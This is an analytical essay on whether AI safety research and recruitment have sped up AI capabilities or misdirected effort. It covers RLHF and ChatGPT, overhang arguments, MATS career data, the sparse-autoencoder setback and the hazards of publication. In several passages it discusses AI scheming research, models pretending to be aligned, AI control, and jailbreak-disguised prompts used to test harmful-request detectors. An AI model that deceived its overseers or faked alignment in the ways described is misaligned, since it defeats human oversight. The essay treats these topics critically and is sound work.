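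OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in this way, in early 2022. Its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November. According to *What just happened?*, it also inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the internet to answer questions. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had argued that WebGPT was alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project for that reason. A colleague on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling them that this was a bad argument.

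Safety researchers clearly developed the technique, but it is less clear how much ChatGPT's success depended on it. Christiano thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues. Ngo objects that this doesn't fit the InstructGPT result, and adds that the larger model in that comparison had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. But the OpenAI sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and ratings, so beating plain GPT-3 doesn't show which of them mattered. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, also pointed out that the model had probably been fitted too closely to its raters' tastes.

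Two later versions of GPT-3 make a better comparison. One learned to imitate model outputs that people had rated highly, and the other also had full RLHF. Christiano had seen tests suggesting a real but modest difference. A commenter on his essay found the first version unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Others warned that the two versions' training data might also have differed.

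Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer another test in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". One commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Another suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but is much better at preventing bad ones. That would reconcile most of this evidence, and it would make RLHF more valuable to a company than you would expect from its average answers.

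### How much sooner

Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the damage from ChatGPT's release. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano accepted this once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He guessed that an increase of this size would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, by one or two weeks. He estimated that the release as a whole would speed it up by one to four weeks.

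Habryka estimated that ChatGPT sped up AGI by eight to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and so sped up AGI perhaps three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between Microsoft and Google. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be four to eight weeks. Christiano credited RLHF with much less, because he thought ChatGPT mainly revealed how good language models already were, and people would have found that out by the time GPT-4 was released.

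Christiano's "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

None of these numbers comes from a model that anyone could check. They also leave out Habryka's biggest worry apart from the lost time, that ChatGPT brought more companies into the race and made regulation harder. One commenter disagreed about regulation, arguing that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

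The speed-up also has to be compared with what the research achieved. Christiano says that RLHF fixed basic problems, gave researchers practical experience and made it easier to produce realistic cases of AI systems misleading their overseers. Sam Marks adds that harder methods need a simple one for comparison. One harder method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge. If debate seemed to work and nobody had tried RLHF, you couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the debating or just from the human ratings.

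But Christiano also concedes that he misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He says he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models. Ngo is more critical, arguing that RLHF was justified by the next step it would lead to, and that this step mostly never happened.

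### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and progress coming more abruptly once they caught up. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he considered time at that stage especially valuable.

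Suppose that AI becomes dangerous enough to study seriously at 80 points of capability and impossible to control at 100, and call the time between them the critical stage. Better hardware adds 10 points a year, and known improvements in training could add 40 points in total. If researchers have already made those improvements, AI starts at 40 points, reaches 80 after four years and 100 after six. If they instead wait five years and then make the improvements at a steady rate over the next two, AI reaches 80 after six years and 100 only eight months later. Waiting adds 24 months before the critical stage but shortens that stage by 16 months. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a month in the critical stage is worth less than one and a half months before it.

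The example assumes that early progress doesn't attract more money for hardware. If early progress doubles hardware growth to 20 points a year, AI that starts at 40 points reaches 80 after two years and 100 after three. In that case, making the improvements early leaves 48 fewer months before the critical stage than waiting would, and only four more months during it.

Ngo criticizes the argument partly because people ignored this possibility. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and he thinks ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. He also notes that several safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If they are right, accumulated hardware was never the main danger, and using it early only brought rapid self-improvement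 closer.

As one commenter points out, Ngo's simpler objection, that doing things earlier lets people do more later, doesn't refute the overhang argument. That argument concerns how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, not how advanced it is in a given year. Still, Marks, who defends much of Christiano's work, now thinks the overhang arguments look bad or "half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who used to find them extremely convincing, says recent events count against them.

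### Interpretability, evaluations and automated research

The claim that safety research speeds up capabilities is weakest for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Ngo praises Anthropic's early interpretability work and says he would support some research that is quite relevant to capabilities if its purpose were to explain something puzzling. Marks is less impressed and says many interpretability researchers think their own field is full of shoddy work. If they are right, that work wastes effort, but it doesn't necessarily speed up capabilities.

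The concern about evaluations is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators need it to find dangerous abilities, but a better way to get a model through a long task also helps the company that sells the model. Some people have kept such methods to themselves. According to Ngo, the independent researcher Janus knew more than a year before it became widely known that models do better when prompted to reason step by step. Someone who had pressed the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise the method is now unsure whether this made any difference, and might not do it again. Keeping quiet may have gained some time, but it can't have gained much more than others took to find the method themselves.

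Automated alignment research is the most serious current case. Ngo says Anthropic has been working hard on it over the past year. A model that is better at alignment research will probably be better at capabilities research too. He says that if such a project had started a few years earlier, it could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Marks defends a version of the plan in which each generation of AI must not take control from humans and must help make the next generation safe in the same way. Much of the necessary work is hard to score automatically, such as investigating an incident and explaining it accurately. Companies already have strong reasons to improve AI at tasks they can score, so Marks thinks that helping to improve it at hard-to-score tasks could favour safety. Ngo answers that nobody has a reliable way to tell how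 close a system is to taking control, so the plan could seem to work until it failed. He also expects new methods of supervising AI to be good enough to train better products but not to control much more capable systems. If he is right, companies will get most of the benefit before the safety problem is solved.

### Testing for spillovers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a test that researchers could apply to their own methods. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety score, and whether it also improves measures of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or performance in Atari games. The aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers would look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

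The second measurement matters because safety scores often rise with general capability. For instance, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs. If each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of detection, a method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has done no more for safety than ordinary progress would. A method that adds the same two points of detection without changing accuracy has improved safety relative to capability.

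By this standard, Hendrycks and Mazeika were already suspicious of RLHF in 2022. They pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can amount to making a model more capable. They raised a similar concern about truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a gain in capability, or by stating its confidence accurately and not saying things it believes are false. They advised safety researchers to focus on accurate confidence and honesty.

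They also considered the objection that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. They answered that plenty of neglected problems don't need such systems, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build them. This reply also applies to Christiano's argument that developing RLHF early did little harm because other people would soon have developed it. If that is true, safety researchers also had less reason to develop it early.

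The test would be most useful for comparing methods within one research area, and less useful for predicting an effect like ChatGPT's, which came through money and public attention. A method could barely change a model's accuracy and still turn it into a product like ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months. Adding commercial value as a criterion would identify such cases, but it would also rule out a great deal of safety work, because customers want AI systems that behave as intended.

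### Safety concerns and the founding of AI companies

People worried about AI risk were involved early on in all three leading companies. Shane Legg was an early member of the LessWrong community and had given talks on the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated aim of making AI benefit humanity. Schulman soon co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda whose lead author was Amodei. Amodei later led the work of scaling up GPT-3, which he justified partly by saying that safety research needed more capable models. Anthropic has the most direct connection, because its founders were former OpenAI staff concerned about safety. Its first paper, on a general language assistant, gave the alignment problem as its motivation, although Ngo points out that the researchers had to build such an assistant before they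 could align it.

These facts leave open whether the companies and their technology would have existed anyway. Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. At OpenAI, Alec Radford then trained transformers on large amounts of text, for reasons that Christiano says also had nothing to do with alignment.

There is better evidence that safety researchers changed how fast some companies moved. DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to language models before Irving arrived from OpenAI. He helped start Gopher, its first large language model, in 2020 and then led development of Sparrow, which used RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he hadn't expected RLHF to work because it "seemed too easy".

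Researchers often defended such work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo replies that the likely "someone else" was another safety researcher, since people concerned about alignment were developing similar systems at all three companies. Suppose any one of three teams would have released a chatbot within a few months if the other two had refused, but nobody else would have for two years. No single team's refusal would have delayed the chatbot much, but together the three teams brought it forward by about two years. Individual impacts can also add up to more than the total. If two founders each needed the other to start a company, each one's impact is the whole company, so adding their impacts together counts it twice.

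So we can't work out the field's effect by adding up what each person changed. A recruit could correctly expect that joining one of the teams would make little difference, even if the field as a whole had made a very large one.

A similar dispute concerns what to include in the field's record. One commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that recruitment has probably been strongly net negative if the founding of the three companies counts as a result of it, but wasn't sure that it should count. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The field has a long public record of warning about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now look to it for help deciding what to do. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the total was still negative. Another reply argued that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks "more blindly"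 and with less time to prepare.

A commenter on Ngo's essay suggests that if people worried about AI had stayed away from the technology, Google, Facebook and university researchers would have kept developing it, but more slowly. The commenter adds that no head of a leading company would have warned about extinction, and anyone who raised it with a senator would have seemed like a total outsider. Another commenter accuses people who say that speeding up AI development makes it safer of "accounting fraud", because they count the good they cause but assume the harm would have happened anyway.

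Habryka's rule is fair, but it doesn't show whether the total is positive. Suppose the field's research did 10 units of good and its techniques did 2 units of harm. If we also count 100 units of harm from the companies, public awareness must have done more than 92 units of good for the total to be positive. Nobody has measured the harm from the companies or the good from public awareness. The rule is also less useful for deciding what to do next, because a funder can pay for public warnings without helping to start another AI company. Writers and academics were giving such warnings before OpenAI existed.

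### Where MATS alumni work

In its alumni impact analysis, MATS found that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. That is about three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety, or fewer than two if the independent researchers are counted. More recently, in the discussion of Bergal's essay, the commenter who writes of "our alumni" said that longer-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for each one in capabilities, or about 12 in capabilities per 100 in safety.

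The commenter doesn't explain the fourfold difference, but part of it could be chance. All three percentages in the earlier analysis would fit a sample of 72 people, in which 1.4% is one person, so one more person working on capabilities could have doubled the rate. Alumni who had moved to capabilities may also have been less likely to answer a survey. People had more time to change jobs before the later data was collected, and those doing temporary independent research would eventually have needed other work. The two counts may have classified jobs differently, particularly at AI companies.

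Neither figure looks alarming if one new safety researcher offsets between 10 and 100 new capabilities researchers, as people on the recruiters' side of the debate have suggested. If a cohort sends 80 people into safety and 10 into capabilities, then at the low estimate the 80 offset 800 capabilities researchers, and the 10 cancel only 1.25% of the benefit. At the high estimate, they cancel about 0.1%. Even if one safety researcher offset only one capabilities researcher, the cohort would do more good than harm.

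One exceptional person could still change the result. At a rate of 10, a single member of the cohort would cancel all its benefit by speeding up AI as much as about 790 typical capabilities researchers, or about 8% of all progress in a field of 10,000. By his own estimate, even Christiano sped up AI by only a few tenths of a percent, which would equal a few dozen typical researchers in a field of that size. Someone who thinks he sped it up 20 times as much would reach a different conclusion.

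A bigger problem is that some people with safety job titles may not be doing safety work. One commenter argued that methods which align today's systems but will fail on much more capable ones should count as capabilities work. Suppose some of the 80 people in safety jobs do no good and speed up AI as much as typical capabilities researchers. At a rate of 10, the cohort would do net harm if about 72 of them were doing this, but at a rate of one, 35 would be enough. Someone with Ngo's view of the field might find either number believable.

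### Leaders and newcomers

A small group of people accounts for most of the documented acceleration. Christiano and Irving developed RLHF for language models, Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3, and Irving helped turn DeepMind towards language models. Amodei was fairly new to AI safety when he led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but not to AI research. Unlike a typical fellow, these people had the skill and seniority to direct teams and large amounts of computing power.

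Most of this also happened before recruitment became broad, since the large fellowship cohorts came after ChatGPT. Recruiting more beginners therefore didn't cause the main examples, though it might have produced more people like the researchers behind them. Christiano himself thinks the strongest case that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models rather than their work on RLHF. Training those models took whole teams, which are easier to staff when there are more recruits.

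An extra researcher in an ordinary capabilities job probably speeds up AI less now than then, because so much money and talent has entered the field. But recruits can still add to the effect of a leader's choice by copying it. A commenter on Ngo's essay says that many junior researchers took up AI control because Redwood was working on it, without understanding Redwood's reasons, and largely wasted their time. Redwood has since moved towards making AI better at conceptual work. The commenter thinks Redwood has explained this choice less fully than its choice to work on control, and expects a greater risk of harm if junior researchers copy it too.

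## Influential research programmes that turn out to be mistaken

Junior researchers who copy a respected group can do harm even if their work never makes AI more capable, because the group may be wrong.

The harm from a mistaken research programme builds gradually. An influential researcher reports a promising result, and funders look for people to extend it. Students choose the topic because it has supervisors and jobs. A few years later, those students are reviewing papers and grant applications, and they may judge other approaches by the standards of their own. By the time somebody refutes the original result, many careers depend on it, and the people it crowded out may have left the field.

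People can be drawn to a research topic for reasons that don't depend on whether the research works. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, on the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

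Slow correction wastes more work when a research programme is growing quickly. A mistaken programme that starts with 10 researchers and doubles every year would use 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150 researcher-years over four years. Finding the mistake after three years would save 80 of those, more than half.

Some of the effort spent on a mistaken research programme is still useful, because researchers can learn from its failure. If 30 of a field's 100 researchers spend two years on an idea with a 20% chance of working, and it fails, everyone has learned something and the other 70 have been pursuing alternatives. If 90 researchers work on it instead, the idea is just as likely to fail, but only 10 are left to look for a better one. Most of the harm comes from so many researchers working on the same idea, and from how long they take to stop.

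### Beta-blockers before surgery

Medicine has a well-documented case of an error that persisted after its evidence was discredited. Doctors hoped that starting beta-blockers, which slow the heart, shortly before an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a team led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans published the first of the DECREASE trials. The team had stopped the trial early because patients taking the drug seemed so much more likely to survive. *Quantity Over Quality* recounts how American health bodies soon adopted the treatment as a standard of good care. The National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices, and other organisations made it a measure of quality, so a hospital that withheld the drug because it doubted the result could look worse.

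In 2008 a trial called POISE, with more than 8,000 patients, found that beta-blockers prevented some heart attacks but that more patients had strokes or died. The European Society of Cardiology nevertheless gave the treatment its strongest recommendation in 2009 for certain patients having high-risk surgery. *Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) describes how the society kept the recommendation at that strength until 31 July 2014. Misconduct had discredited the DECREASE trials in 2011, and in 2013 Cole, Francis and their colleagues pooled the remaining trials and found that starting beta-blockers before surgery raised deaths by 27%.

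The 27% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 60%. According to *Beta-blocking agents in cardiovascular disease*, it comes from nine trials with 10,529 patients. Cole and Francis write of 11 trials, possibly because they counted two from the DECREASE series. A later review of 16 trials and 11,446 patients estimated a 17% rise, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 54% rise. If 25 in every 1,000 patients would have died without the drug, a 27% rise means about seven more deaths and a 17% rise about four, but the true effect could be zero. Some people have claimed that the European advice caused 10,000 deaths a year in the UK. *Beta-blocking agents in cardiovascular disease* points out that nobody knows how many doctors followed it, so the real number is probably much smaller.

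Official guidance still recommended the treatment for three years after the main evidence for it was discredited. That delay is better established than the death toll. An honest mistake might have lasted even longer, because a finding of misconduct prompts people to reconsider. The error came from the head of a prominent research group, and official bodies spread it. Having more junior cardiologists in the field would not have made the error more likely, and one of them might have been willing to check the evidence.

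### Star scientists and large fields

A single case can't show how often established figures hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for a general pattern by studying what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still doing research. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive, so that trends affecting both groups would cancel out.

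After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version of Azoulay and colleagues' study. This new work drew on different earlier research and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited. To the researchers' surprise, it came mainly from people entering from other fields, not from the star's existing competitors.

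Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Stars didn't seem to keep them out by controlling money or journals. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's remaining collaborators were tight-knit or controlled access to funding or publication.

A highly cited paper can open a new topic without refuting an old one, so these results don't show that the stars were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. But if AI safety works at all similarly, where recruits come from matters a great deal. In this study the fresh ideas came from people who had not collaborated with the stars, and a fellowship that pairs each newcomer with an established mentor produces collaborators.

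The number of recruits may matter too. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes more papers, its central ideas become more entrenched. New papers also become less likely to disrupt existing work, and they struggle to get published, read and cited unless they build on work that is already famous.

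Limited attention could explain this. Someone who reads 50 papers a year can cover a tenth of a field that publishes 500, but only a thousandth of one that publishes 50,000. In the larger field, readers have to choose papers by reputation, and a good idea from an unknown researcher can easily go unread. Doubling the number of researchers might then double the number of papers extending the dominant approach without doubling the chance that anyone replaces it.

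However, a field's age might be the cause. A young field may try many ideas, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The fields they studied also average more than 370,000 papers each, so the results are weak evidence about whether a field of 1,100 people should grow to 2,000. They would be more relevant if AI safety grew many times larger, and they are more relevant to recruiters who assume that more people will automatically bring more ideas.

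### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In 2025 a leading AI safety team tested a method in which it had invested heavily. A language model represents each fragment of text as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to describe the whole list as a combination of a few meaningful ingredients, called latents. Training works as follows:

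1. The SAE reads the activations, x, and gives each latent a strength, f. Most strengths should be zero. Some of Google DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 latents.
2. Each latent has its own direction, d, which is a list as long as x. The SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, b, to rebuild the activations.
3. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following total as small as possible:

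‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (number of latents in use)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations, and the second penalises the use of many latents. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and try to name the concept it represents. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal something unexpected, such as signs of deception. Some people hoped that SAEs would eventually provide a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts.

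There is no list of a real model's concepts to check SAEs against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared SAEs with linear probes, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with known tricks for getting past safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that asked only how many words an alarming request contained. They tested both on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks that weren't in the training data.

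They expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe was almost perfect, scoring a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

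SAEs did help to clean the data. One latent responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They based this partly on other negative results, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led that project in a MATS stream run by Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Google DeepMind study. They found that adding SAEs to a researcher's existing tools didn't improve results across 113 classification tasks, even when training data was scarce or noisy.

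*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how researchers who wanted SAEs to succeed were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they tried harder to find a good alternative. In one test, SAEs beat the simpler methods on 19.6% of tasks when only the SAEs could combine information from the whole text. When a simpler method could do so too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

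Some people thought the comparison was unfair. A commenter on the Google DeepMind study argued that a model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels, so an SAE that correctly found the model's concept would score badly. The commenter suggested that a better test would be whether SAEs help predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. Sam Marks replied that he had never expected a complete inventory. He values interpretability mainly for situations where nobody can collect the labelled examples a linear probe would need to separate good reasoning from bad. One of his main demonstrations used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier without labels for gender, but he conceded that a simple technique had since done well on the same task, which made him less confident.

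These replies defend SAEs as one tool among several, as Smith and colleagues do, but they don't defend the amount of effort the field had put into SAEs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Nobody has measured what research this surge displaced, but work on linear probes is a plausible candidate. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and think companies could already use them to monitor models with little compute.

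The correction was quick by medical standards. The beta-blocker advice lasted about 15 years from the first DECREASE trial, while Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAEs had been the hot topic in mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half. Later in 2025, according to Transformer, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its wider mechanistic interpretability work. The experiments were cheap to run, and no official body had made SAEs compulsory. The forum that hosted Google DeepMind's results also promoted them partly because they were negative.

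The correction is still incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., February 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. People were still asking such a basic question, which suggests that the method had kept its following. Some warnings came much earlier. A commenter on the Google DeepMind study says that a 2023 MATS project found that simple methods worked very well, but that the results appeared only as a single figure in a longer paper.

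### AI scheming and the ape-language studies

A research programme is harder to correct when people disagree about what would count as failure. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught apes to use signs and reported that the animals were learning language. Herbert Terrace, who led one of these projects, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers.

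In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, risked repeating the ape researchers' mistakes. Those researchers had read human traits into animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Summerfield and colleagues say that people worried about AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret" behaviour that looks rogue. They add that a small group of overlapping authors, who already believed that very powerful AI could come soon, wrote most of the papers on scheming.

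This criticism is about methods and doesn't imply that scheming is impossible. Even if every study from 2025 had over-interpreted its results, a later system could still scheme. As the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox, Summerfield and colleagues want more careful research because they take the risk seriously.

One reply is that researchers' shared beliefs are a reason to check their results, not evidence that the results are wrong. The comparison with apes is also imperfect, because a sceptic can't rerun Nim's upbringing with different teachers but can often run the same AI model thousands of times, changing one detail of the scenario at a time. This makes over-interpretation easier to detect if researchers share their materials and someone without a stake in the answer checks the results.

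There is also pressure against alarming results. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Independent researchers may overstate scheming while companies understate it, and these biases needn't cancel out. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) treat deception by AI systems as a major threat to most alignment methods, but call the evidence for it tentative.

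No single test has settled this dispute the way linear probes settled the question about detecting harmful requests. In late 2025, Transformer still described the field as unusually walled off. The critique may have improved individual experiments, but such improvements are difficult to see from outside.

### More critics or more followers

Dung and Mai mainly examine what happens when different safety methods fail for the same reason. They begin with ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards all fail under the same conditions, that chance is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

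They then assess seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. RLHF, a version that uses feedback from AI instead of people, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have almost all their weaknesses in common. All three could fail in any of these conditions:

- AI capabilities become very advanced or improve in sudden jumps.
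- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave in many others.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The three methods have overlapping weaknesses because they depend on the same standard way of training models, which also makes them easy to adopt. Methods with different weaknesses tend to be harder to adopt. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, because each covers many of the other's weaknesses. They present their assessment as exploratory, and it rests more on theoretical judgement than on experiments.

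If their assessment is roughly right, which methods recruits work on matters more than how many recruits there are. Suppose the existing methods have a 10% chance of all failing together. Ten new teams that refine those methods without removing the shared weakness would leave the risk at 10%, while one team that builds an independent safeguard that fails half the time would cut it to 5%. But AI companies have most reason to hire people for the cheap methods, so recruits who follow the jobs will tend to work on methods that could fail together.

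Extra people make little difference if they all learned the same assumptions and so make the same mistakes, as with the unilateralist's curse. Growth therefore adds critics mainly when recruits bring knowledge the field lacks or keep up ties with people outside it.

Several of the field's habits discourage independent judgment. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academics who study language complain that this insularity leads new interpretability researchers to rediscover existing methods. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired a team, told the publication Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Recruiting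 widely won't add much independence if newcomers still need the same few people's approval to get work.

But the SAE case shows that insiders can be good critics. Kantamneni and Engels were working under Nanda, one of the method's best-known researchers, who supported the project even though it might expose the method's weaknesses. They also knew the method well enough to test it fairly, which an outsider might not have. This is encouraging, although it depended on Nanda's willingness to be proved wrong. The MATS and Google DeepMind results are also less independent than they look, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

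Finding an error is partly a best-shot good, since one convincing refutation can be enough and extra recruits make one more likely. But the people who set priorities and award grants decide whether to act on it, and they remain few however many recruits arrive. Kantamneni and Engels's results helped to change what Google DeepMind worked on because their mentor was on the team that made the decision. The MATS participants who reported good results from simple methods in 2023 had no comparable effect.

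## Safety publications that can enable harm

A correct result can do harm too. Attackers who read a paper about a weakness in AI safeguards learn that the weakness exists, which can save them months of failed attempts. Some papers supply a tool that is as useful to a censor or a criminal as to a safety team. And because AI companies train models on text from the internet, later models may learn from a paper about how an AI system could deceive people, even if nobody intends harm.

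### Estimating the harm from publication

Somebody else will usually make the same discovery eventually, so publishing a hazardous finding mostly changes when people learn about it. The expected net harm is roughly

p × D × m − B

where p is the chance that someone misuses the finding, D is the damage per month if they do, m is the number of months by which publication brings the finding forward, and B is the harm that defenders prevent because they know about it sooner. A negative result means that publication does more good than harm.

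Suppose a researcher discovers a weakness in chatbots' safeguards just before a company releases a new model. There is a 10% chance that criminals will exploit the weakness, which would cause 20 units of harm a month. If the researcher publishes now, the company can strengthen the model before release and prevent 10 units of harm.

| | Rediscovery after one month | Rediscovery after two years |
|---|---|---|
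| Expected damage from misuse | 2 | 48 |
| Harm that defenders prevent | 10 | 10 |
| Expected net harm | −8 | +38 |

With these numbers, publication is worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have learned of the weakness within five months. It could also be worthwhile in the two-year case if companies can repair the weakness completely. If that takes three months, the expected damage from misuse is only 6 units, and publication prevents 4 units of harm overall. But nobody can repair a model that people have already downloaded.

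The rediscovery time is hard to estimate, and there are few examples to learn from besides Janus's early discovery of step-by-step prompting. Researchers also have a motive to guess low, because they can then excuse publishing by saying that someone would have found the weakness next month anyway. The relevant date is when attackers would have learned of it. If ten other safety researchers discover the weakness next month and all keep quiet, attackers still don't know about it, although the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that one of the ten will publish.

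A larger field shortens the rediscovery time. If one team would take 24 months on average to find the weakness, 24 such teams working independently would take about one month. This assumes that each team is equally likely to find it in any month. As with the teams developing chatbots, each paper would make little difference on its own, but together the teams would bring the finding forward by almost two years.

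The formula also gives the same answer for very different risks. A 10% chance of 20 units of damage a month has the same expected value as a 0.01% chance of 20,000 units. A field could publish 100 findings of the rarer, more destructive kind and have a 99% chance of seeing no misuse, so the absence of misuse is weak evidence that its publications are safe.

### A warning from drug discovery

In 2021, a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to speak about how people could misuse its AI. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and had even worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they wrote that they had never considered misuse. They then showed that their software for designing medicines could also design poisons. In less than six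 hours, it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

They described the result in a journal in 2022, withholding some details from readers but letting the journal's reviewers see them. They made none of the molecules and didn't check whether anyone could, so they demonstrated a danger only in the design stage. An attacker would still have to produce and use a poison. They also pointed out that similar software was freely available and that hundreds of companies did this kind of work. If so, someone else might soon have had the same idea, and the warning could reach many people who had never considered it.

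The scientists called for controlled access to such tools, a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethics training. In a 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told US agencies to assess whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### When alignment itself helps the wrong people

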